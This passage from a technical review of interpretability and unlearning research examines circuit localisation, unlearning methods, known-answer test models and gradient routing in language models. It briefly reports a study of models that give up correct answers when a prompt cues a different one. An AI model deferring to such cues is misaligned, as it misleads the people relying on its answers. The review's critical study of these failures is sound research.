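Removing a behaviour such as toxic writing is a different problem, because there is no list of facts to forget. In an early attempt in 2023, Maximilian Li, Xander Davies and Max Nadeau reduced toxic text from GPT-2 by ablating a few edges between its components. They cut the circuit directly instead of retraining the model's weights. However, a model that produces less toxic text may still be able to produce it. Guo and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models trained to be less toxic still contained representations of toxicity that were no longer triggered.

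Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, doubt that a capability belongs to particular components at all. They assume that each capability depends on a few directions spread over many weight matrices, and search for those directions by training LoRAs, the small add-ons mentioned earlier. Each add-on changes a matrix's response to only two input directions. The aim is to shrink

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

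towards zero, so that the model can no longer tell the two apart. In the Mary and John example, the two names would become equally likely. Penalties keep the add-ons small, concentrate them in few places, and discourage any effect on general text.

Fu and colleagues compared SCALPEL with eight methods that locate important components and add noise to the top ten. On the two-name task in Llama-3.2-1B, SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 11.1 to 11.2, and the average score on 24 other tasks fell from 0.50 to 0.49. Adding noise to the components located by causal tracing lowered accuracy by 38 points, but it raised perplexity to 104 and reduced the average score on the other tasks to 0.04.

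SCALPEL demonstrates well that a behaviour can be disabled without wrecking the model, but it is a weak test of localisation. Its changes are trained to spare other abilities, while the competing methods add noise that is not. A fairer comparison would train the same add-ons at the locations each method chooses and at random locations.

The accuracy figures are also imprecise. Fu and colleagues describe test sets of 20 to 40 examples, so a five-point difference may amount to two answers. For common-sense reasoning in Llama-3.2-1B, they report a drop of 21 points in one experiment and 36 in another. Across six models, the drop on this task ranged from 10 to 38 points, with little change in other abilities. Their main experiments measure a model's abilities immediately after the change, not whether brief retraining would restore the behaviour.

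## Does a located circuit stay valid while the model is trained further?

Located attention heads often keep their role through further training, but it is much less clear that training only those heads works better than training a random selection of the same size. Unlearning methods such as CLUE and LOCUS find the important parts of a model once and then train only those. This "locate, then update" approach assumes that the circuit found before training is the right place to train, but training may shift the computation to other parts, including frozen ones.

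Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and used Edge Pruning to extract circuits throughout training. Each node in these circuits is a single weight matrix, such as the query matrix of one head. The 15 datasets included two-name sentences, arithmetic and factual questions. In most runs, they trained the model on a target task and a second task, usually the science questions of OpenBookQA, to preserve its ability on the second task.

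### Three measures of change

Circuit distance compares the effect of every edge before and after training:

circuit distance = sum over all edges of |effect after − effect before|

An edge's effect is how much the output changes when the researcher patches that edge. Suppose a model has three edges, and an edge belongs to the circuit if its effect is above 0.3. The table shows two invented outcomes of training.

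| Edge | Before | After, outcome 1 | After, outcome 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

In outcome 1, the distance is 0.6 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the circuit has moved from A and B to B and C. In outcome 2, every effect has doubled and the circuit is still A and B, but the distance is also 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.4. Chen and colleagues divide the sum by the largest range of effects observed. This makes tasks comparable but does not distinguish a circuit that moves from one that gets stronger.

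Circuit stability measures whether the search finds the same circuit on different examples. Chen and colleagues run it on two random samples, each a fifth of the target data, and rank the edges by effect. Stability is the average rank correlation over such pairs of samples:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an edge's two ranks and n is the number of edges. If the edges rank A, B, C on one sample and B, A, C on the other, ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Chen and colleagues take high stability to mean that the model has settled on a way of doing the task.

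Circuit conflict uses the logical formulas from CLUE:

circuit conflict = number of clauses in the smallest contradictory subset of (target formula AND second task's formula)

For example, if one clause needs part B on and another needs it off, the conflict count is 2. In CLUE, contradictions arise because the forget circuit has to fail. Their source is less clear when the model should do both tasks, so this count is the hardest of the three to interpret.

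### Skills and knowledge

Circuits changed throughout unrestricted training, and the attention parts usually changed more than the MLP parts. Chen and colleagues relate this to the difference between skills and knowledge. Skills are ways of handling whatever is in the prompt, such as completing a repeated name (Induction) or reversing a list (Reverse). They depend mostly on attention heads. Knowledge is stored facts, which FEVER and zsRE test, and it depends more on MLP blocks. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 0.00001.

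| Task | Type | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | Skill | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reverse | Skill | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER | Knowledge | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE | Knowledge | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The pattern did not hold on a task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, where the MLP distance (0.95) was slightly larger than the attention distance (0.89). Circuits also changed when the model was trained on 500 examples that it already got right. Its accuracy on three tasks fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, and the distances were about as large as in ordinary training on those tasks. Adding more tasks for the model to retain increased the distance, but using 100,000 training examples instead of 500 hardly affected it.

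Some of the measured movement may be noise from the search. A stability of 0.66 means two searches of the same model disagree considerably on different examples. Stability was lower for attention than for MLP blocks, so noise would inflate the attention distances more. Chen and colleagues do not report the distance between two searches of the untrained model, which would show how much of the movement to discount. The Induction circuit also contained 75% of the attention matrices, so it hardly narrowed down where to train.

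### Heads that keep their role

Testing an old circuit in the newly trained model avoids the ambiguity of circuit distance. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* with 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses to recall which object is in which box. They ablated all the other heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. The old circuit still achieved 97% of the full model's accuracy in a version trained on conversations, and 88% and 89% in two versions trained on arithmetic. Random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right.

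A fresh search of the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. In this case, training added to the circuit without replacing it. However, neither kind of training targeted the box task, and the base model could already do it fairly well.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks they could not yet do well. In Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuning raised accuracy on one set of additions and subtractions from 18% to about 80%. Relative to their number, the circuit's edges changed two to three times as much as its nodes. This suggests that training mostly changed the connections between components that were already in use. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they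 compared base and instruction-tuned models. The circuits through which an irrelevant number influences an answer were in the same layers, but their most important edges differed.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) give the best evidence that an attention circuit can persist through further training, in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They studied why models give up a right answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". They located eight attention heads behind this behaviour in Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Then they trained the base model themselves on about 200 general examples without cues, and it began to follow cues in chat format. Resetting the same eight heads to their values without the cue undid 54% to 73% of the changed answers. Resetting random heads undid at most 3%.

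But training can change how a model responds to cues through weights outside such heads. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into instruction-tuned models, the models followed cues about as much as before. In two other models, a final stage of reinforcement learning made cues more effective. Swapping attention patterns in six layers below the located heads between the versions before and after this stage moved each version's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. Freezing everything except the located heads during this stage would have prevented these changes in the lower layers.

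How much a circuit changes may also depend on the training method. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. After two epochs, the new circuit included 59.0% of the original circuit's heads with supervised fine-tuning and 72.5% with reinforcement learning. Each circuit contained about half of all the heads, so unrelated circuits would share about half their heads by chance. The 59.0% overlap is therefore weak evidence that the circuit survived supervised fine-tuning.

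"The same circuit" can also mean the same procedure carried out by different parts. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked how Pythia models perform the two-name task during pretraining. Some heads lost their role and others took it over, while the overall procedure stayed the same. After such a change, a list of weights to train is out of date even though the explanation of the procedure still holds.

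### Does it help to train only the circuit?

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B on arithmetic: training all the weights, only the 800 matrices in the circuit, or 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP. Both restricted versions did better than unrestricted training, and neither clearly beat the other. When they varied the selection from 500 to 4,000 matrices, accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% for circuits and between 72% and 75% for random selections. They see an advantage for circuits of 3,000 to 3,500 matrices, but it is small, and circuits that large contain nearly 80% of the matrices.

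One explanation for why localisation has seemed to work is that researchers mostly tested it on facts stored in MLP blocks, which change slowly, so an old circuit is still roughly right after training. An experiment tested this by comparing unlearning hazardous biology with unlearning Induction. For biology, training the circuit produced 2.0 percentage points more forgetting than training random matrices and kept 1.6 points more accuracy on the retained task. For Induction, the advantages were 0.3 and 0.8 points. The differences are in the predicted direction, but are small and come from one task of each kind.

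Earlier results also fit this argument poorly. Lee and colleagues stored facts in known MLP neurons, which should be the ideal case for localisation, but found that unlearning worked equally well at other neurons. The supposed advantage for knowledge may be small or absent.

In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for circuits. They located the heads that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct uses to judge the sentiment of Indonesian text, on average 63 of 512. They then trained only those heads and the small rescaling layers on 25 to 100 examples in one of four related languages, such as Javanese. Removing the located heads lowered accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, compared with 14% for random heads from outside the circuit. Yet training the random heads improved accuracy in the new languages almost as much as training the located ones.

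The circuit's advantage was clearer on other tasks. The model recognised emotions correctly 40.2% of the time after only the circuit was trained, and 36.1% after only random heads were. For identifying a text's topic, the figures were 69.3% and 64.3%. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the circuit was again better on emotions, by 3.3 points, but worse on topics, by 1.8. Most of the protection came from training few weights, since accuracy on emotions fell to 6.1% when Nur'aini and colleagues trained the whole smaller model. But they used the same learning rate throughout, and a lower one might have done less damage.

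Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, used localisation to improve mathematical reasoning. Their method has three steps:

1. Compare right and wrong solutions to a word problem, and find the token at which the model's reasoning turns right or wrong.
2. Learn which heads and MLP neurons favour the better token when their outputs are doubled.
3. Train only those components to prefer the better token.

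Gemma-2-2B gained 11.4 percentage points from changes to 1.59% of its components. The abstract gives the figure as "as little as 1.59%", but this was the largest share selected in any of the four models. Gemma-2-9B gained 7.4 points from changes to 0.17% of its components.

The same training without any restriction on components raised the smaller model's accuracy by 12.1 points and the larger one's by 6.8. The gains therefore came mainly from the training examples, which concentrate on the token where the reasoning goes wrong. A better method of choosing that token increased the larger model's gain from 4.1 to 7.4 points. With this method, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most 2 points with or without the restriction. With the cruder method, the larger model lost 4.0 points on trivia questions without the restriction and 0.4 with it, so the restriction may sometimes protect other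 abilities. The experiment shows that training a few components is enough, but it can't show that these particular components are necessary because it didn't compare them with a random selection.

The table compares results on the target task. "Wrong" is the aim in the unlearning experiments.

| Experiment | Located parts | Random parts | All weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, biology answers wrong | 73.6% | 71.6% | 68.5% |
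| Chen and colleagues, Induction answers wrong | 95.5% | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Nur'aini and colleagues, sentiment right, 1B model | 54.4% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| Nur'aini and colleagues, sentiment right, 3B model | 58.7% | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| Prakash and colleagues, maths right, Gemma-2-2B | 52.5% | – | 53.2% |
| Prakash and colleagues, maths right, Gemma-2-9B | 88.1% | – | 87.5% |

### Separating the circuit from sparse training

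In these experiments, the choice of circuit accounts for little of the gain on the target task. Training a small set of weights can work well wherever in the model they are. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that training randomly chosen weights worked as well as standard methods that train few parameters. In a 13-billion-parameter model, training 0.001% of the weights gave results within 2% of training 0.1%. The sparsest selections needed unusually high learning rates, so a random selection can look worse than it is if researchers reuse a learning rate chosen for a different setup.

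To attribute a result to the circuit, researchers need to compare the circuit with random parts of the model outside it, matched for layer, type and number of trainable parameters. They should repeat the random draw several times, tune the learning rate separately for each selection, and test the abilities that the model should keep. Matching the layers matters because Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the stage of processing can make a difference even if the exact choice of neurons does not.

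*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) comes close to this design. It studies models that compare two images, and trains either the located heads, random heads from the same layers, or other heads that attend strongly from one image to the other. Training the located heads worked better than training the random ones. The other high-attention heads closed about 40% of that gap in one of four comparisons, and did about as well as random heads in the other three. The advantage of the located heads therefore seems to come from more than their layer or a general tendency to attend between images.

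A further comparison could show whether old circuits fail because they are out of date or because location hardly matters. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model without restriction and located the circuit afterward, then returned to the original model and trained only that circuit. On arithmetic, this worked better than training only the circuit located before fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues had found a similar benefit in Pythia-1.4B. They trained LoRAs in every layer, with larger ones in the five layers where the circuit's edges had changed most. This raised accuracy by between 0.5 points (multiplication and division) and 10.5 points (number sequences) compared with putting the larger LoRAs in five random layers, with the same number of parameters. Both results suggest that the choice of layers can matter if it is based on an up-to-date circuit. But both methods require fine-tuning the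 model once to find out where to fine-tune it, so they offer little practical benefit unless researchers can predict the later circuit.

Chen and colleagues suggest that gradients might help with the prediction, because they indicate where training will push the weights. On arithmetic, circuits found with EAP, which uses gradients, did change less during training than those found with Edge Pruning (1.27 against 1.55). The smaller change brought no gain in accuracy, which was 73% with EAP and 74% with Edge Pruning.

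## Can models with known mechanisms calibrate the methods?

When training a located circuit works no better than training random weights, either the location does not matter or the search found the wrong circuit. Researchers can't tell which from experiments on ordinary models, because nobody knows where those models' mechanisms are. They have therefore built known-answer models, in which they choose a mechanism's location in advance. These models have exposed faults in localisation and unlearning methods, but have been much less useful for predicting which method will work best on an ordinary model.

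### Checking one method against another

In an ordinary model, researchers can check a localisation method only against another localisation method. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), for example, tests a corrected version of attribution patching by how well it finds the heads that activation patching ranks highest. On the two-name task in GPT-2, plain attribution patching found 19 of the top 20 heads and the corrected version found all 20. Plain attribution patching missed head 4.11, which it ranked 27th and activation patching ranked 7th.

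This is a fair test of how well a shortcut approximates activation patching. It is not evidence that GPT-2 relies on those 20 heads, although the paper calls them the "ground truth". For instance, patching one head at a time underestimates the importance of the backup name movers, so a method that correctly found them would score lower.

The same problem affects stored knowledge. *LACUNA* points out that if one attribution method defines where a fact is stored, scoring a second method against that location measures only whether the two agree, and both could be wrong. The problem also affects circuits traced by hand. Researchers traced the two-name circuit with path patching, and later work found that the circuit leaves out parts that explain many of the model's errors.

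To calibrate a method, researchers need a model whose mechanism they know without having searched for it, and a score for how closely the method's result matches that mechanism. They also need a reason to expect that a method that scores well will work on ordinary models, which has been by far the hardest of the three to provide.

### Training a model to follow a given program

The most direct way to know a transformer's mechanism is to write it. A tool called Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. However, most of the weights and activations in such a transformer are zero, so it is a poor stand-in for a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained transformers to follow a given program. They assigned each step of the program to an attention head or MLP block, then trained with three losses:

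- **Behaviour:** the model must give the right output.
- **Interchange:** when an assigned component receives its activation from another input, the output must change just as the program's output would if the same step received its value from that input.
- **Strictness:** when any other component receives its activation from another input, the output must stay the same.

An example shows why the strictness loss is necessary. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 in a single step, and the model adds up the outputs of three components. Component A, which the researchers assigned to the step, outputs 3x + 2, while B and C output x and −x. The model is always right because B and C cancel. It also passes the interchange test. With x = 1, replacing A's output with its value for x = 5 gives 17, as it should. But replacing only B's output in the same way gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 instead of 5, so B affects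 the answer although it is supposedly outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained without the strictness loss often had such components.

They trained each model until it passed both kinds of intervention every time on held-out inputs. They also tested other ablations, and found that only components in the circuit affected the output under mean ablation, but some components outside it also did under zero ablation. The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, and setting that constant to zero can change the answer. The known circuit therefore fully accounts for what varies between inputs, but it leaves out constants that the model's output can depend on.

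Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the collection's 86 models to compare search methods, scoring each method by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside it. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. A learned mask over edges scored slightly lower, and plain EAP did poorly.

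That ranking conflicts with earlier results on ordinary models, where EAP recovered manually identified circuits better than ACDC did. The training method may explain the conflict. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every intervention succeeded. EAP multiplies by a gradient, so such small gradients would make it less accurate on these models even if it worked well on others.

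Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their models are. The weights in one model's first MLP block had almost the same distribution as those in an ordinarily trained model. When they removed the parts that ACDC rejected, accuracy in their models also followed accuracy in ordinarily trained models more closely than it did in Tracr models. Both comparisons used ordinary models of the same size trained on the same simple programs, so they provide little evidence of how well the results apply to a language model. Each model in the collection also does only one task.

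### A built-in two-name circuit

Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model for their benchmark, MIB, and tested the same search methods on it and on ordinary language models. The trained model has six layers with four heads each and carries out a simplified version of the two-name circuit. One step finds where a repeated name first appeared, a second passes that position on, and a third raises the logits of all the other names.

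The table compares the methods' results on this model with their results on two-name sentences in GPT-2 Small. For GPT-2 it gives CMD, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's. Information flow routes uses no interventions and selects an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input.

| Method | Built-in circuit, ROC AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, CMD (lower is better) |
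| --- | --- | --- |
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, mean activations | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, mixing embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, mixing activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Learned masks (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Patching every edge was the best method on GPT-2 and the worst on the built-in circuit, where it did worse than random. Mueller and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of prompts, which is also how they explain its weak result on Qwen. But too few prompts should push the score towards 0.5, not far below it. The known circuit could also be defined too coarsely. In the two-name model of Gupta and colleagues, which this one closely follows, each step belongs to a whole layer. An idle head there would count as part of the circuit, and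 a method would be penalized for correctly giving it a score of zero.

Information flow routes and EAP-IG with mixed embeddings tied on the built-in circuit, but on GPT-2 their CMD scores were 0.28 and 0.03. Using mean activations slightly improved EAP on the built-in circuit but made it much worse on GPT-2. Some of this disagreement may come from the scores. The built-in circuit score measures whether a method finds the right edges, and CMD measures whether the edges it finds reproduce the behaviour. Random edges should average 0.5 on the built-in circuit, so their score of 0.44 suggests small differences on this one model mean little.

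Gupta and colleagues call their collection a worst-case test and argue that methods that fail on it will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The result for patching every edge is evidence against this, since it shows that a method can fail on a known-answer model and still find an excellent circuit in GPT-2.

### Writing personal data into chosen weights

For stored knowledge, the largest known-answer models come from *LACUNA*, a testbed for unlearning. Its researchers started with OLMo models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and invented profiles of 1,200 people, drawn from an existing synthetic dataset. They stored the profiles as follows:

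1. Divide the profiles into six groups.
2. Give each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no weight in more than one group. The embeddings, the rescaling layers and the last two layers are not eligible.
3. Continue pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people. Ordinary text updates every weight, while text about a person updates only the weights of that person's group.
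4. Train small add-ons in the last two layers so that the model answers questions about the profiles.

The masks are fixed before training on the profiles begins, so the location does not depend on an attribution method. With masks of 1% or 2%, the models did not memorise enough to be useful. Even at 5%, they memorised less than with unrestricted training, and the final test sets include only data that the models could recall. Three groups supply the forget set and the other three supply the retain set, so the true location of the forget set is 15% of the eligible weights.

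The tests cover email addresses, phone numbers, driver's licence numbers and cities of birth. For each, the models should forget the data of 100 people and keep the data of another 100. The researchers compared four methods:

- **AlphaEdit** edits MLP blocks in a few early and middle layers.
- **MemFlex** uses gradients to find the parts of the model where the forget and retain sets differ most, and trains only those.
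- **SimNPO** trains all the weights with a simplified form of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model.
- **OracleGrad** receives the true forget mask and trains only those weights, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

To measure precision, they treated the unlearning method's changes as its guess about where the data is. Each weight gets a score, such as the size of its change, and the ROC AUC is the probability that a random weight inside the mask scores higher than a random weight outside it. Suppose a model has four weights:

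| Weight | In the forget mask? | Size of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | 0.3 |
| C | No | 0.5 |
| D | No | 0.1 |

There are four ways to pair a weight inside the mask with one outside it. The inside weight changed more in three of them (A and C, A and D, B and D), so the precision is 3/4 = 0.75. If the changes were unrelated to the mask, the expected value would be 0.5. A method that changed both A and B but neither C nor D would score 1.

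The researchers also tried other scores, including how far each weight moved back towards the value it had before the profiles went in, and reported whichever score gave each method its best result. The table shows the results for email addresses. "Still right" is the percentage of tokens the model still predicts correctly in the addresses it was meant to forget, and MMLU is in percentage points.

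| Method | Still right, 1B | Still right, 7B | MMLU change, 1B | MMLU change, 7B | Precision, 1B | Precision, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 9.8% | −1.8 | −28.8 | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0.915 | 0.911 |

The best ordinary method, SimNPO, was barely more precise than chance. OracleGrad's high precision is unsurprising, since it could change only weights inside the mask. It would have scored exactly 1 if it had changed all of them. Ties count as half, so a score of 0.915 would be expected if about 17% of the permitted weights had stayed the same.

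The most informative comparison is between MemFlex and OracleGrad in the 7-billion-parameter model. They scored the same on forgetting and MMLU, and both models still predicted every token of the retained data, although the MemFlex model gave the full retained answers a probability close to zero, so it was more damaged than these scores suggest. Despite the matching scores, MemFlex had spread its changes regardless of where the addresses were. Tests of a model's answers therefore can't show whether unlearning changed the weights that stored the data.

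It is less clear that the ordinary methods are bad at localisation. The mask is scattered evenly over the eligible weights, so it covers about 15% of almost any large weight matrix. AlphaEdit and MemFlex select whole matrices or larger parts, so no selection they make can do much better than another. Their precision was no better when measured only within the parts they had selected. The researchers also tested whether a classifier could detect the effects of masked training in the weights, and it did little better than guessing. This makes the test hard to game, but it may also mean that the weights contain almost no trace of the mask for a legitimate method to find.

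### Does the true location protect against relearning?

To test relearning, *LACUNA* retrained each model to answer questions about other people whose data it had memorised. *LACUNA* then asked the model for each forgotten item 200 times and counted the people whose data appeared at least once. The models leaked many people's email addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad.

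OracleGrad lost its advantage over SimNPO on the numerical fields, where the two were equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked no phone numbers even with MemFlex, which had a precision of 0.500. The larger model generally leaked much less than the smaller one, and the researchers don't know whether it had forgotten more or their attack was too weak.

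A model might also partly guess an email address from a person's name, particularly in 200 attempts. It would help to know how many addresses a model would get right without having seen the profiles.

*LACUNA* concludes that precise unlearning leads to more robust erasure. The experiment can't establish this, because OracleGrad differs from the other methods in both its training loss and its location. Applying the same loss to a wrong mask of the same size would isolate the effect of location. Lee and colleagues ran that control on facts stored in known MLP neurons and found that targeting the right neurons gave no advantage, but they did not test relearning.

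The choice of retain set may also make the task easier. When the forget set contained email addresses, the researchers used a different kind of data for the retain set because some methods performed badly when both sets held the same kind. A model can then succeed by refusing to give anyone's email address, a shortcut like never answering "basketball".

### When the facts are known but their location is not

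Researchers can also use known-answer models to test what an edit does to related facts. In a real language model, it is hard to list everything that should change when one fact does. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a 31-million-parameter Pythia model entirely on invented facts such as (125, 2, 48), which means that the value of relationship 2 for subject 125 is 48. Their basic dataset has 120,000 subjects with six relationships each. Subjects, relationships and values never share a token, so one kind of fact can't interfere with another through its wording. The researchers knew every fact the model had seen, although they did not choose where it stored them.

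In one dataset, one relationship always determines a second. When Iofinova and Alistarh used ROME to change the first for one subject, the edit succeeded every time, but the second changed with it only 90% of the time. They also tried to make the model forget the first relationship completely by training it to give the same answer for every subject. Full fine-tuning did this well but left the second relationship almost untouched, so anyone could still work out the "forgotten" values from it.

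Another dataset imitates chains of facts, such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Editing Mary's employer almost never changed where she lived. The model had probably memorised each person's city separately instead of learning to derive it from their employer. It could hold facts about only 80,000 subjects in this dataset, a third fewer than in the basic one, although the links between employers and cities would take up very little space. If it did memorise the cities separately, editing the employer alone could not be expected to update the city, however well the researchers located the employer fact.

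Because the model is small, Iofinova and Alistarh could fine-tune every combination of its six layers. For a single edit, training the MLP block or the attention heads of any one layer was enough. Their version of causal tracing identified the first layer at the subject's position, which was also the best layer for ROME. But when they made ten edits by fine-tuning, training the last layer was among the best ways to preserve other facts, and the tracing results gave little indication of this. The best layer to edit therefore depended on the editing method as well as the model. This supports the earlier finding that tracing can sometimes suggest a layer for ROME but is not a general guide to where edits work.

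### Networks whose weights can be read

Some networks are simple enough to inspect after unlearning. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks that learn logical formulas such as "(a and b and c and d) or (e and f and g and h)". Each group in brackets is a clause, and the network has to detect whether the input satisfies at least one. After training, some neurons have large positive weights on the variables of one clause, so a researcher can see where the network stores that clause. Other neurons suppress false alarms.

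Kodama and colleagues tried to remove a network's knowledge of one clause using gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. The task-vector method trains the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Distillation trains a randomly initialized network to imitate the original on data without the clause. They tuned all three methods so that the network no longer detected the erased clause but still detected the others.

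They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 rounds, using either examples of the erased clause or only examples of the other clauses. A network has recovered if it detects the erased clause at least 80% of the time. The distance in the table is the cosine distance between the old and new weights for the clause, where 0 means they point the same way and 1 means they are unrelated.

| Method | Distance from original weights | Rounds to recover, trained on the erased clause | Rounds to recover, trained on other clauses | Never recovered, trained on other clauses |
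| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | – | 100% |

Gradient ascent and the task vector hid the clause but left its weights almost unchanged. Training on other clauses often brought it back, although nothing in the training data described it. Recovery was more common when the clauses shared variables. After gradient ascent, for example, the proportion of networks that never recovered the clause fell from 54% to 17%.

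To see how the clause returned, Kodama and colleagues compared the direction of the recovery with that of the original erasure. If restoring two weights required a move of (3, 4), a move of (0.6, 0.8) would lie entirely along that line, while a move of (1, 0) would have 60% of its length along it. After task-vector erasure, this share averaged between 91% and 100%. Random movement would give about 30% to 40% for vectors of the sizes used. The measure ignores whether a move goes forwards or backwards, but the clause's return suggests that the weights were moving back.

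In this experiment, all the networks relearned the clause when they trained on it, including the distilled ones whose original encoding was gone. Relearning from the erased material is therefore weak evidence that knowledge remained, unless it is faster than learning from scratch. Recovery from unrelated data is much better evidence, because a network can't learn a clause from examples that don't contain it.

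### What carries over to ordinary models

Results from models with known mechanisms carry over best when they refute a general rule, because one counterexample is enough, even if the model is atypical. Missing answers after unlearning don't prove that the weights that stored the data have changed. A better faithfulness score doesn't guarantee a better circuit either. On ten models from InterpBench, Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of equally large circuits, even with resampling, and sometimes scored an altered circuit above the known one. Small artificial models can't show how often these failures happen in ordinary models.

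Rankings of methods on models with known mechanisms carry over poorly to ordinary models. Plain EAP looked poor on InterpBench and good on GPT-2, and patching every edge went from worst to best. The precision scores in LACUNA may depend just as much on the design of the test. Ordinary training does not assign facts to random individual weights. If it tends to store them in the MLP blocks of certain layers, as some evidence on fact lookup suggests, a method that chooses whole blocks could do well on an ordinary model and still score 0.5 on LACUNA.

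OracleGrad's results are probably too optimistic for ordinary models. LACUNA stores the forget and retain sets in separate weights, so there is little entanglement between them. In the ordinary model that Chen and colleagues tested with CLUE, many of the parts used for the hazardous knowledge were also used for the retained task. Even a perfect map of where that knowledge is stored would not have shown which parts they could safely remove. Such a map may not exist, because, as *LACUNA* acknowledges, dense models may not store memories in any particular place.

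Changing how a known-answer model stores its knowledge would show how much the methods' scores depend on the model's design. LACUNA reports preliminary experiments that gave each group of profiles whole attention heads and MLP neurons instead of scattered weights, and the models memorised the data about equally well either way. Running the same unlearning methods on both versions would show whether any of them can find more structured storage. For sensitive data, LACUNA suggests the more direct solution of confining it to chosen weights during training, so that nobody has to search for it later.

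## Does confining knowledge to chosen weights during training make removal easier?

Before training a model, developers can choose which weights will store certain knowledge, then delete those weights after training. In small models, this removes the knowledge about as thoroughly as leaving the relevant text out of training, and it works better than leaving text out when some of the relevant text is unlabeled. The technique was invented to remove knowledge, but *LACUNA* used it to create models with known answers.

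### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method. In ordinary training, the gradients from each example can change any weight in the network. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A mask of 1 leaves a gradient unchanged and a mask of 0 blocks it, so researchers can choose which part of the network learns from which text.

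They tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Expand:** Add extra neurons to some layers.
2. **Route:** Train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the forget stories, lower the learning rate of the original weights in those layers, sometimes to below zero.
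3. **Ablate:** Delete the extra neurons, then train very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

When every forget story was labeled, leaving those stories out of training held up best after the model was retrained on 64 of them. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better, even after the retraining. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, increasingly so as more text was routed.

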